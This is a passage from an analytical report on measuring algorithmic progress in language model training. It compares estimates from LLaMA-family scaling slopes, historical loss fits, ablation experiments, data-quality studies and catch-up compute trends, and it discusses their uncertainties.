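Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. The slope of a line through all models combines the effect of compute with that of better training recipes, because recipes improved as compute grew. Meta used nearly the same architecture and data for every model size within a LLaMA family, so b should be constant within a family and any difference in ability should come from compute. Ho's team had enough data for three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1.

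Once k is known, b can be calculated for any model whose ability C and training compute F are known, using b = C − k ln F. The value of b reflects architecture, optimizer, data and post-training. It also reflects factors that are not efficiency gains, such as compute spent on a teacher model, longer reasoning when the model answers, or training aimed at particular tests. It cannot be used to tell who made an improvement, because a dataset written by an AI model and an optimizer designed by a person both raise b.

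The team checked whether training aimed at specific benchmarks was inflating the scores by comparing each model's ability on benchmarks that AI companies advertise with its ability on benchmarks that they don't. Models did 0.12 units better on the advertised ones, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. But even a bias this small would matter, because at the team's average slope, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in compute.

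### The sixfold estimate

The average slope across the three families is 0.168, so ten times as much compute raises ability by 0.39 units. Among models that were the most capable at their release, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year.

Since a rise of Δb is worth a factor of e^(Δb/k) in compute, the yearly efficiency gain is

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9.

That is the sixfold figure. The team also repeated the calculation with each family's own slope.

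| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Yearly efficiency gain, most capable models | Yearly efficiency gain, highest b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |

The last column tracks the model with the highest b at each date rather than the most capable model. The model with the highest b may be small and far less capable. With the average slope, this measure gives a gain of about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. One reason to expect a higher number than for the most capable models is that a company trying to build the strongest possible model may tolerate a lot of waste. But a record b can also come from underestimated compute or an unusually favorable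 set of tests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reports a 41-fold difference in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after adjusting for developer and release period. A trend through the record values of b will pick up some of this spread.

The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because they reflect the uncertainty in how fast b rose but treat k as exactly known. Dividing the ends of each interval for b by k and taking the exponential reproduces the intervals for the most capable models, which confirms this. With only four models per family, k is very uncertain. Three families are also too few for a precise statistical estimate of the rate. If their slopes were a random sample of possible families, a standard 95% interval for the average slope would run from about 0.07 to 0.27,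 and the yearly gain from less than 2 to more than 500.

### Three slopes for the same history

Every row of the table covers the same models over the same period, and only the assumed slope changes. The table therefore doesn't show progress accelerating from 5 times a year with LLaMA to 20 times a year with LLaMA 3.1.

A short reconstruction makes this clear. Ability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. At the average slope, better recipes supplied 0.297 of that, which leaves 0.253 for compute. Compute must then have grown by e^(0.253/0.168), or about 4.5 times a year. The rise in ability and the growth in compute describe what happened, whatever value k takes. For any slope, the old recipe would have needed e^(0.55/k) times as much compute to deliver a year's improvement. Companies supplied 4.5 times as much, so the recipe must account for the rest:

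yearly efficiency gain ≈ e^(0.55/k) / 4.5.

| Assumed slope k | Extra compute the old recipe would have needed | Growth in compute | Implied efficiency gain | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 16× | 4.5× | 3.5× | 4× |
| 0.18 (LLaMA) | 21× | 4.5× | 4.7× | 5× |
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 98× | 4.5× | 22× | 20× |

This reconstruction is original to this report. It is slightly approximate because the 0.55 comes from a broader set of models than the 0.297, but it still comes close to all three published rates from a single history. The estimated gain from recipes is largest with the flattest slope.

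The result is sensitive to its inputs. In the formula, lowering k by 10% raises the efficiency gain by more than 40%. Without LLaMA 3.1, the average slope would be 0.19 and the headline result would be about fourfold a year instead of sixfold.

### Why the LLaMA 3.1 slope is flatter

Ho's team could not explain the flat slope. They considered distillation, which could bring the small models' performance closer to the large one's, but to their knowledge Meta had not distilled the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models. They were more suspicious of this family's results than of the other families' but saw no strong reason to exclude them.

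Their reason for dismissing distillation may be incomplete. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions that Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. This differs from the pre-training distillation Meta later used for Llama 4 Maverick, but it could have a similar effect on benchmark scores.

The remaining explanations and the calculations that test them are original to this report, and use scores published by Meta and Epoch AI. The flat slope also appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's public version of the scale, which now combines 41 benchmarks and uses larger numbers. *Interpreting ECI* gives scores for the Llama 2 models that rise from 98.4 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 116.8 for the 70-billion one, or 18 points for ten times the compute. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-8B* page lists a score of 116, and its *Llama 3.1-405B*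 page lists 128. That is a rise of 12 points for 53 times the compute, or only 7 points per tenfold increase.

Meta trained all sizes of LLaMA 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger models took more compute almost entirely because they have more parameters. The slope therefore measures the gain from a larger model, which may differ from the gain from dividing extra compute sensibly between size and data. The single token count cannot explain why LLaMA 3.1's slope differs from Llama 2's, the steepest of the three, because Meta also used one token count for all sizes of Llama 2.

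**Overtraining of the small models** doesn't explain why the line is so flat, because it makes the line steeper. As calculated earlier, Llama 3 8B took 5.5 times as much compute as its balanced equivalent, while the 405-billion-parameter model was close to balanced. If we counted only the compute the small model needed, the gap in compute between the two would widen from 53-fold to about 290-fold with no change in their abilities, and the line would be even flatter.

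The same correction matters for the other families. The smallest Llama 2 model took about 1.8 times the compute of its balanced equivalent, and adjusting for this lowers the family's slope from 0.20 to about 0.16. By the approximate formula above, this raises the yearly gain from about 3.5 to about 7. So if the leading models are reasonably balanced, slopes from families whose models were all trained on the same number of tokens make algorithmic progress look slower than it was.

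Epoch AI describes both LLaMA 3.1 entries as instruction-tuned, meaning Meta trained them further to follow requests. Its Llama 2 entries appear to be base models. If this extra training helps a small model more than a large one, it would narrow the gap between their scores.

Meta's MMLU results for base models can test whether post-training explains the newer models' flatter slope, since base models have had none. The formula for scores makes ability a linear function of the log-odds of the score s, ln(s/(1 − s)). From Llama 2 13B to 70B, MMLU rises from 53.8% to 69.7%, or 0.93 units of log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. From Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 405B, it rises from 66.6% to 85.2%, or 0.62 units. The newer slope is a third flatter on MMLU and more than half flatter on the ECI, so post-training may explain part of the flattening on the ECI, but not all of it.

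**Benchmark saturation.** The S-shaped formula allows for scores bunching up near 100%, but not for mistakes in a benchmark's answer key, which keep even a perfect model below 100%. If the true ceiling on MMLU were 92%, the 405-billion-parameter model, at 85.2%, would be much closer to the top than the formula assumes, and its estimated ability would be higher. Recalculating the log-odds with that ceiling gives 1.09 units per tenfold increase in compute for Llama 2 and 0.91 for the newer models, a difference of 17% instead of 34%. The 8% error rate is only an illustration, but it shows that saturation could account for about half of the flatness on this exam. Saturation should matter less on the harder benchmarks in the dataset.

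**Data that helps small models more.** In Meta's experiments with mathematics questions, described in the last section, the 8-billion-parameter model improved substantially and the largest one hardly changed. If other parts of the Llama 3 data had a similar effect, the new recipe's flatter slope is real rather than a measurement error, and the efficiency gain from Llama 2 to Llama 3 shrinks as models get larger.

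These straight lines may also mislead when extended far beyond the models they were fitted to. Extending Llama 2's MMLU line to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B predicts 91% for the old recipe, well above the newer model's actual score of 85%. Even with the 92% ceiling, the prediction is 87%. Meta's newer recipe was surely not worse than its old one, so the Llama 2 line must bend, probably because models along it keep getting larger while their training text stays at 2 trillion tokens.

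Measurement noise could also produce much of the difference. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives LLaMA 65B a score of 109.7, with an interval from 101.7 to 114.1, which is more than four times as wide as the score gap between LLaMA 65B and the model half its size. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritises testing leading models and has patchier results for small ones, which are needed to fix the lower end of a family's line. Ho's team counted four models in each family, but Meta released LLaMA 3.1 in only three sizes, so the fourth must be a variant or a close relative with a somewhat different recipe.

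Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using log-odds on MMLU-Pro, and found no significant change over time in the effect of compute. This is the broadest outside check, and it suggests that the slope did not flatten across the industry. So the 20-fold estimate is the weakest of the three, although the correction for overtraining is a reason not to dismiss higher rates altogether.

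### Whether to count distilled models

The main estimate leaves out distilled models because their training compute does not include the teacher's, but outsiders often cannot tell which models were distilled.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model at release, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Synthetic text creates the same problem, since many recent models were trained on it and few developers disclose how much they used.

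Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objects on principle to excluding the benefit of using existing models to help train new ones, since developers will normally do this. He also criticises the team for basing its main result on twelve models while saying that a simpler method, which uses more models, has too little data to be reliable.

Distilled models should count when the estimate is used to predict how soon a smaller company can match today's best model, since that company can train on the best model's outputs, but not when it is used to predict how far the best model itself will advance, since that model has no stronger one to learn from. The choice matters little for this dataset. Including distilled models added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15, which made the average slope 0.1625 and the yearly gain about fivefold.

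### Other estimates from the same data

The paper's appendix tries several alternatives, and the results vary much more with the method than with the treatment of distilled models.

| Method | Slope k | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA families, most capable models | 0.168 | 6× (1 to 50) |
| LLaMA families, highest b | 0.168 | 9× (3 to 40) |
| Distilled models and Qwen 2.5 included | 0.1625 | 5× |
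| One line through all models, most capable models | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) |
| One line through all models, highest b | 0.22 | 3.5× (2.6 to 4.8) |
| Regression on compute and release date | about 0.12 | 20× (7 to 40) |
| Falling compute within narrow bands of ability | not needed | 10× (2 to 400) |

The paper does not report the regression's slope of 0.12, which follows from the published yearly rise in b of 0.37 and the 20-fold gain. A single line through all models, without release date, has a slope of 0.22. The regression also fits many models at once, but including release date shifts almost half of the effect from compute to date, and the data do little to determine the right split. Errors in the compute estimates also lower the regression's slope, so the 20-fold figure is more likely to be too high than too low. The slope from the LLaMA families lies between 0.12 and 0.22.

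The team also compared models trained with about the same compute, which measures improvement without needing the slope k. Across 19 levels of compute, the median rise in ability was about 0.4 units a year, somewhat more than the 0.297 in the main estimate, with results ranging from 0.1 to 1.6. Converting the median into a compute saving does require k, and a value of 0.168 gives about elevenfold a year.

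Two estimates that do not use the LLaMA slope are lower. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared across the industry raised effective compute 7.5-fold between their earliest and latest periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year. Their method attributes any lasting advantage of one developer over others to that developer, so the shared rate excludes it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the open model gpt-oss-20b. They took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the essay estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

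These results make a rate between 3 and 10 times a year more plausible than the extremes, but they give no good reason to prefer exactly 6. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a slope from Epoch AI's work of about 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold increase in compute, or 15 points per tenfold increase. They consider it the best-measured quantity in their model of how AI might speed up its own development. The Llama 2 scores rise at about that rate, while the Llama 3.1 scores rise at less than half of it.

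Cunningham and colleagues say the slope can be used this way only if a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho's team also assumed this, because they had too few leading models at widely different levels of compute to test it.

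## Eleven years of progress, and the experiments that tried to reproduce it

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. This is the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, and it also assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. It is based on models published between 2012 and 2023, mostly before LLaMA. People did practically all the research behind those models, so the estimate is a useful baseline for judging whether AI has changed the pace since. It implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient in nine years. When researchers at MIT rebuilt the main inventions of the period and measured them in small experiments, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times.

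### A halving every eight months

Anson Ho, who later led the study of the LLaMA families, and his co-authors collected more than 400 models with published results on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one mostly from newspapers. They knew the loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data for 231 of these models. They used at most three models from any one paper, which excluded about 50 more.

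They then changed the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues so that each parameter and each training token counts for more as the years pass:

L = E + A/(N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β.

Y is the publication year and Y₀ a reference year. The rates a and b describe how fast a model of fixed size, trained on a fixed amount of text, comes to perform like a larger model trained on more text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at the rate a + b and the halving time is ln 2/(a + b). The central values in the fit work out to about 0.06 for a and 0.90 for b, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. The published median is 8.4 months.

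These values attribute nearly all the progress to better use of data, but this split is uncertain. Shifting progress from b to a makes the fit only slightly less accurate, and only the sum of the two rates is statistically significant. The method also can't separate better text from algorithms that learn more from the same text.

The usually quoted gain of three times a year is the middle of a very wide range. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a gain of between 1.8 and 6.3 times a year. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a wider range of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year.

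The factor of 22,000 comes from extending the trend from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and noted that no pair of models in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000. They also warned that some inventions might help only large models. Over the same years, developers increased their training compute about a millionfold, and the team attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to that increase.

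The method is also poor at detecting changes in the pace of progress. The team checked whether progress sped up after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but that their test could easily miss a weaker one. It could therefore also miss a moderate speed-up caused by automated research.

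### Whitfill's objection

The formula treats every developer's recipe as equally good at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this assumption can bias the result.

Random differences between developers would do little harm, but each developer chooses how much data and compute to use after seeing how good its recipe is, and this can bias the fit. If the developers with the best recipes also train on the most data, the fit will attribute part of the recipe's benefit to the data, overestimating what more data achieves and underestimating progress over time. The bias goes the other way if a developer with a good recipe can lead the field without using much data. Whitfill finds both possibilities plausible.

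To see how much this could matter, he simulated models using the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method returned 16.5% a year when the correlation between recipe quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that these figures depend on how widely he assumed recipes differ.

The data exponent β suggests that the published estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues found a β of about 0.04, while experiments with a fixed recipe give about 0.37. The rate b is the yearly improvement in the data term divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes b nine times too large. Using 0.37 instead lowers the yearly gain in data efficiency from about 2.5-fold to 1.1-fold.

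Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and selection bias is only one possible cause of the low exponent. Ho and colleagues think the range of their data may explain it. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where their curve has a similar slope to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. The ninefold correction is therefore possible but far from established. As a remedy, Whitfill proposes experiments in which the researcher, rather than the market, decides how much compute each recipe gets.

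### Removing one invention at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and six colleagues, mostly at MIT, describes such experiments. Neil Thompson, one of the seven, also worked on the 2024 estimate. The team first took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. Each run used 20 training tokens per parameter and took about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Training LLaMA 65B took several hundred million times as much.

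They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. At that loss, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%.

| Newer component | Older component | Function | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Transforms values inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Marks the position of each token | 1.44× |
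| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | Keeps values in a stable range | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | A simpler form of normalization | 1.09× |
| Cosine schedule | Earlier schedules | Sets how the optimizer's step size changes | under 1.05× |
| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters | 1.67× to 1.87× |

If these gains were independent, they would multiply, and switching the activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule would make training about 3.5 times as efficient. The team built a "retro" Transformer with all four older components and found that the modern one was only 1.33 times as efficient. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 times. The team attributes the shortfall to interactions between components, with an old component performing worse in a modern model than in the model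 it was designed for.

The same thing happened over the longer span from LSTMs to the modern Transformer. Most language models before the Transformer were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Multiplying the separate improvements since then predicts a gain of 21.7, but the team measured 7.9. Papers that introduced an invention also tended to report larger gains than later comparisons did. If an AI research agent found ten changes that each saved a factor of 1.2 when tested alone, multiplying them would predict a gain of 6.2, but the actual gain from combining them would probably be smaller.

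The team took three other gains from the literature because they are hard to test at this size: a factor of about 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, 3 from better datasets and 1.6 from better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a combined gain of 76. Reaching 22,000 would take a further factor of 290, which these gains don't account for.

Some of the missing gain may not show up in models this small. The vocabulary had 50,257 entries, and a model with 3.6 million parameters has room for only about 64 numbers per entry. The table that converts tokens into numbers must therefore hold roughly nine-tenths of the parameters, which leaves very little of the network for the new components to improve.

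### Gains that grow with compute

The team next trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million and fitted a curve to the best loss at each budget. Here C is training compute in FLOP:

- modern Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093
- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

The Transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, gives efficiency gains over the LSTM of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The curves above give about 6× and 23×. So a thirtyfold increase in compute roughly quadrupled the Transformer's advantage without any change to either design.

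This improvement is scale-dependent. Setting the two losses equal shows that the gain grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

The retro Transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so the team treats the four later changes as scale-independent. That assumption is reasonable for small models but less safe for large ones, because the difference in exponents, if it is real, would double the value of those changes over the seven orders of magnitude between the small experiments and the budgets of 2023.

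The other scale-dependent improvement in the study is the rebalancing of model size and data described earlier. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. The newer rule increases both at about the same rate. The older rule wastes more compute as the budget grows, so the gain from replacing it also grows.

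Gundlach's team extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, trained by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 100% |

At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the team's training budget for 2025, the Transformer and the rebalancing make up 91% of the total gain. According to Ho's essay, the earlier version of the paper found a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at about 10²³ FLOP. These budgets follow a trend for notable models in general and are well below those of the largest models. LLaMA 65B took about 40 times the 2023 budget.

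The team says its estimate of a 3,360-fold efficiency gain differs from the older estimate of 22,000-fold by a factor of only 6.5. But the team's estimate covers eleven years, while the older one covers about nine. The estimates imply gains of 2.1-fold and 2.8-fold a year, and the higher rate compounds to about 90,000-fold over eleven years. Compared over the same eleven years, the estimates differ by a factor closer to 28.

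### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend their curve by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents can greatly change the total. When the team varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without fixing that point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The current abstract gives a total of 6,930, but the main text and the sensitivity analysis use 3,360.

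It is also hard to compare a design that thousands of people have tuned with one that they abandoned. The team found little literature on training LSTMs at scale and acknowledged that better settings might narrow the gap, though two-layer LSTMs performed worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size they tried. On the other hand, they trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers gain more from long passages than LSTMs do, so training on longer ones might have widened the gap.

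The estimate for the rebalancing is weaker than it looks because it relies on the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain at 2023 budgets is about 2.4-fold instead of 3.7-fold. Developers also hadn't followed Kaplan's rule exactly. At GPT-3's budget, the rule calls for a model of about 510 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, a balanced model would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6. The total hardly changes, though, because the team compared LSTMs directly with well-balanced Transformers, so a lower figure for the rebalancing means a higher one for the Transformer. Nearly the whole result therefore depends on the difference between two slopes.

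Ho and colleagues had used historical models to estimate the Transformer's gain at only 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This is weaker evidence against 352 than it looks, because their formula used the same exponents for every architecture and so could not represent an advantage that grows with compute. Some of that advantage would instead have shown up as progress over time, because later models were also larger. They did test a few formulas with changing exponents, which fitted about as well as the one they chose.

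Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's team showed "conclusively" that the standard model of algorithmic progress is wrong. The claim is fair for the shape of the model, since the Transformer's advantage grew within the range of the experiments. But the size of the effect at 10²³ FLOP is still largely a guess.

### The case for better data

Another explanation for the rapid gains is that most of them came from better training text. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's newer Qwen3. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Llama 2 probably retains more information from obscure old forum posts, but no benchmark measures that. Companies also spend heavily on data. Ho's essay notes that the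 data-labelling company Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have billions of dollars in data-related costs.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view by a different route. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, changes to the learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, some 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, better data 8, better algorithms 5 and more efficient use of the chips 2.5. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says that he has never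 trained a language model.

A direct experiment followed in September 2026, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages popular on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered it with a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model. Patel and Han scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

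If these two gains multiplied, they would come to 44 times over six years, but the experiment shows a joint gain of only about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. A developer who already had the 2025 data would thus have gained little more from the 2025 recipe. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The compute savings are evidently not independent in this way, so "twelve from data and four from models" overstates how cleanly the credit divides.

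There are also reasons to doubt that data matters as much for large models:

- A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, as Patel and Han point out, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of it.
- Heavy filtering leaves less text, and a large model would have to read it many times over.
- Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until no filtering at all worked best.
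- Some recipe changes, such as those that keep very large training runs stable, are worth nothing in a run that would have been stable anyway. Patel and Han suspect that this was the main contribution of model research.

The experiment is also biased in the other direction. All the collections came from public sources, mostly the same web archive, so the experiment leaves out synthetic text, distillation and anything companies pay experts to write. Such data may matter even more than filtering.

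Which of the two explanations fits better depends on the measurement. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections, mostly Wikipedia text. As Byrnes argues, training on better mathematics problems does little to help a model predict Wikipedia, so data is a weak explanation for the halving every eight months up to 2023. The Transformer's growing advantage fits that period better. The estimates based on LLaMA families use benchmarks and mostly cover later models. LLaMA 65B was already a Transformer with 21 tokens per parameter, so neither of the two large changes can explain a gain measured from LLaMA onwards. That gain can come from better data, post-training or newer scale-dependent designs.

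Mixture of experts may be one of these. Gundlach's team assumed a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

### Ho's best guess of tenfold a year

After weighing both explanations, Ho still estimates a gain of about tenfold a year, probably between 2 and 50, as quoted in the introduction. That is well above the estimate in his 2024 study, mainly because it includes post-training, whereas the study covered only pre-training. Later work that he co-wrote credits early reasoning models with a one-off gain of roughly tenfold on mathematics and science tests.

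Ho gives several reasons to believe that progress is rapid. Different methods produce similar estimates, a gain of several times a year, although their error bars together range from about 1.1 to 300 times. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gives 2 to 5 times a year, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has guessed about 4. Ho lowers his estimate only slightly to account for developers training for the tests, because the models also do better on other work.

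Ho doubts that the known causes explain a tenfold gain every year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer recipe should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Scale dependence accounted for only 2.23 times a year in the version of Gundlach's paper he discusses. Data could explain the rest, but some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text still found very fast progress. He does think data explains recent gains better, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

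Amodei's guess may also count some gains twice. Byrnes gives the example of a company that adds chips, which then spend more time waiting for one another, and writes better software to restore the old level of use. The company may see a 1.5-fold efficiency gain from the software, but an outsider has already counted the extra chips as more compute.

The experiments suggest that efficiency in pre-training alone improves more slowly than tenfold a year. Gundlach's team finds a gain of 2.1 times a year with compute growing, Patel and Han find 1.57 on small models, and Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 with data and model size fixed. None of these experiments covers post-training, private data or distillation, so they don't refute a tenfold rate. But if the rate is near ten, most of the gain must come from things no public experiment has measured.

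### Old ideas at a larger scale

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how scale dependence changes the accounting of progress. In it, ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the known algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

Suppose that T is 100 and that researchers raise A from 100 to 1,000. Ability stays at 100 × 100 = 10,000. Some years later the company buys more chips and raises T to 1,000, and ability jumps to 1,000,000. The standard method divides ability by compute, which gives 100 before the purchase and 1,000 after it. The result looks like a tenfold gain in efficiency in the year the company bought the chips, even though nobody discovered anything that year. If the company had started using AI researchers a few months before, people might well have credited them with the gain.

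The real effect is weaker but still large. Gundlach's team considered a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built with the same recipe. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it shows no progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are. By this estimate, growth in compute alone, with an architecture invented in 2017, could produce nearly half (measured on a logarithmic scale) of the yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues found.

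Forethought estimates what would have happened without the growth in compute, using figures from the earlier version of the paper. With the compute actually used, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers again accounts for most of the 155-fold gain. Whether progress could continue with fixed compute matters greatly for predictions of an intelligence explosion.

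Current researchers deserve some credit for the gains from older ideas, because somebody has to make a design work on a hundred times as many chips. Much of the model research that Patel and Han describe is work of this kind. It may also suit AI systems, as may data work. Patel and Han mention the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by filtering the text differently, training a model, and seeing whether it does better.

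To separate the gains from new research from those of older ideas, a company would need to train its previous recipe at the new scale and compare the results. For a frontier model this would roughly double the compute bill or more, so companies compare recipes on small models and extrapolate, as Meta did for Muse Spark. Because the reference is the developer's own recent recipe, the comparison excludes gains from the Transformer or Chinchilla's rule, but it cannot show who found the improvements.

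## The cheapest model at each level of ability

Comparing finished models captures the effects of post-training, private data and distillation, which the public experiments leave out. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, published in December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute identified the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, then measured how fast that minimum fell. He found that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, well above most of the estimates described so far.

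The figure covers only catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers match a score that an earlier model already reached. The best models can improve much more slowly.

### From scores to a yearly rate

Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and ability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. He kept only models whose compute estimates were rated "confident" or "likely", and corrected a few entries he thought were wrong.

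He then set a threshold at every fifth point of the index, from 5 to 65. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it in order of release and kept those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. He plotted the logarithm of their compute against release date and fitted a straight line. If the line falls by s powers of ten a year, the yearly gain is a factor of 10^s.

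At a score of 25, for example, the line starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024 and trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Over the following year, six more models set a new low for training compute. One of the later ones was LG's EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, which has 1.2 billion parameters. Training a model that small takes about 340 times less compute than training Llama 3.1 405B on the same amount of text. The fitted line falls by 2.32 powers of ten a year, which is a 210-fold gain in efficiency.

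The table gives the results for every bar that has a line. The range in the sixth column comes from refitting the line with one model removed at a time.

| Minimum score | Models that reach it | Models on the line | Length of the line | Yearly gain | Yearly gain with one model removed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 29 months | 16× | 9 to 22 | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 13 months | 70× | 1.2 to 10 million | 5 |
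| 15 | 57 | 6 | 28 months | 11× | 8 to 13 | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 28 months | 8.6× | 8 to 33 | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 12 months | 210× | 50 to 320 | 9 |
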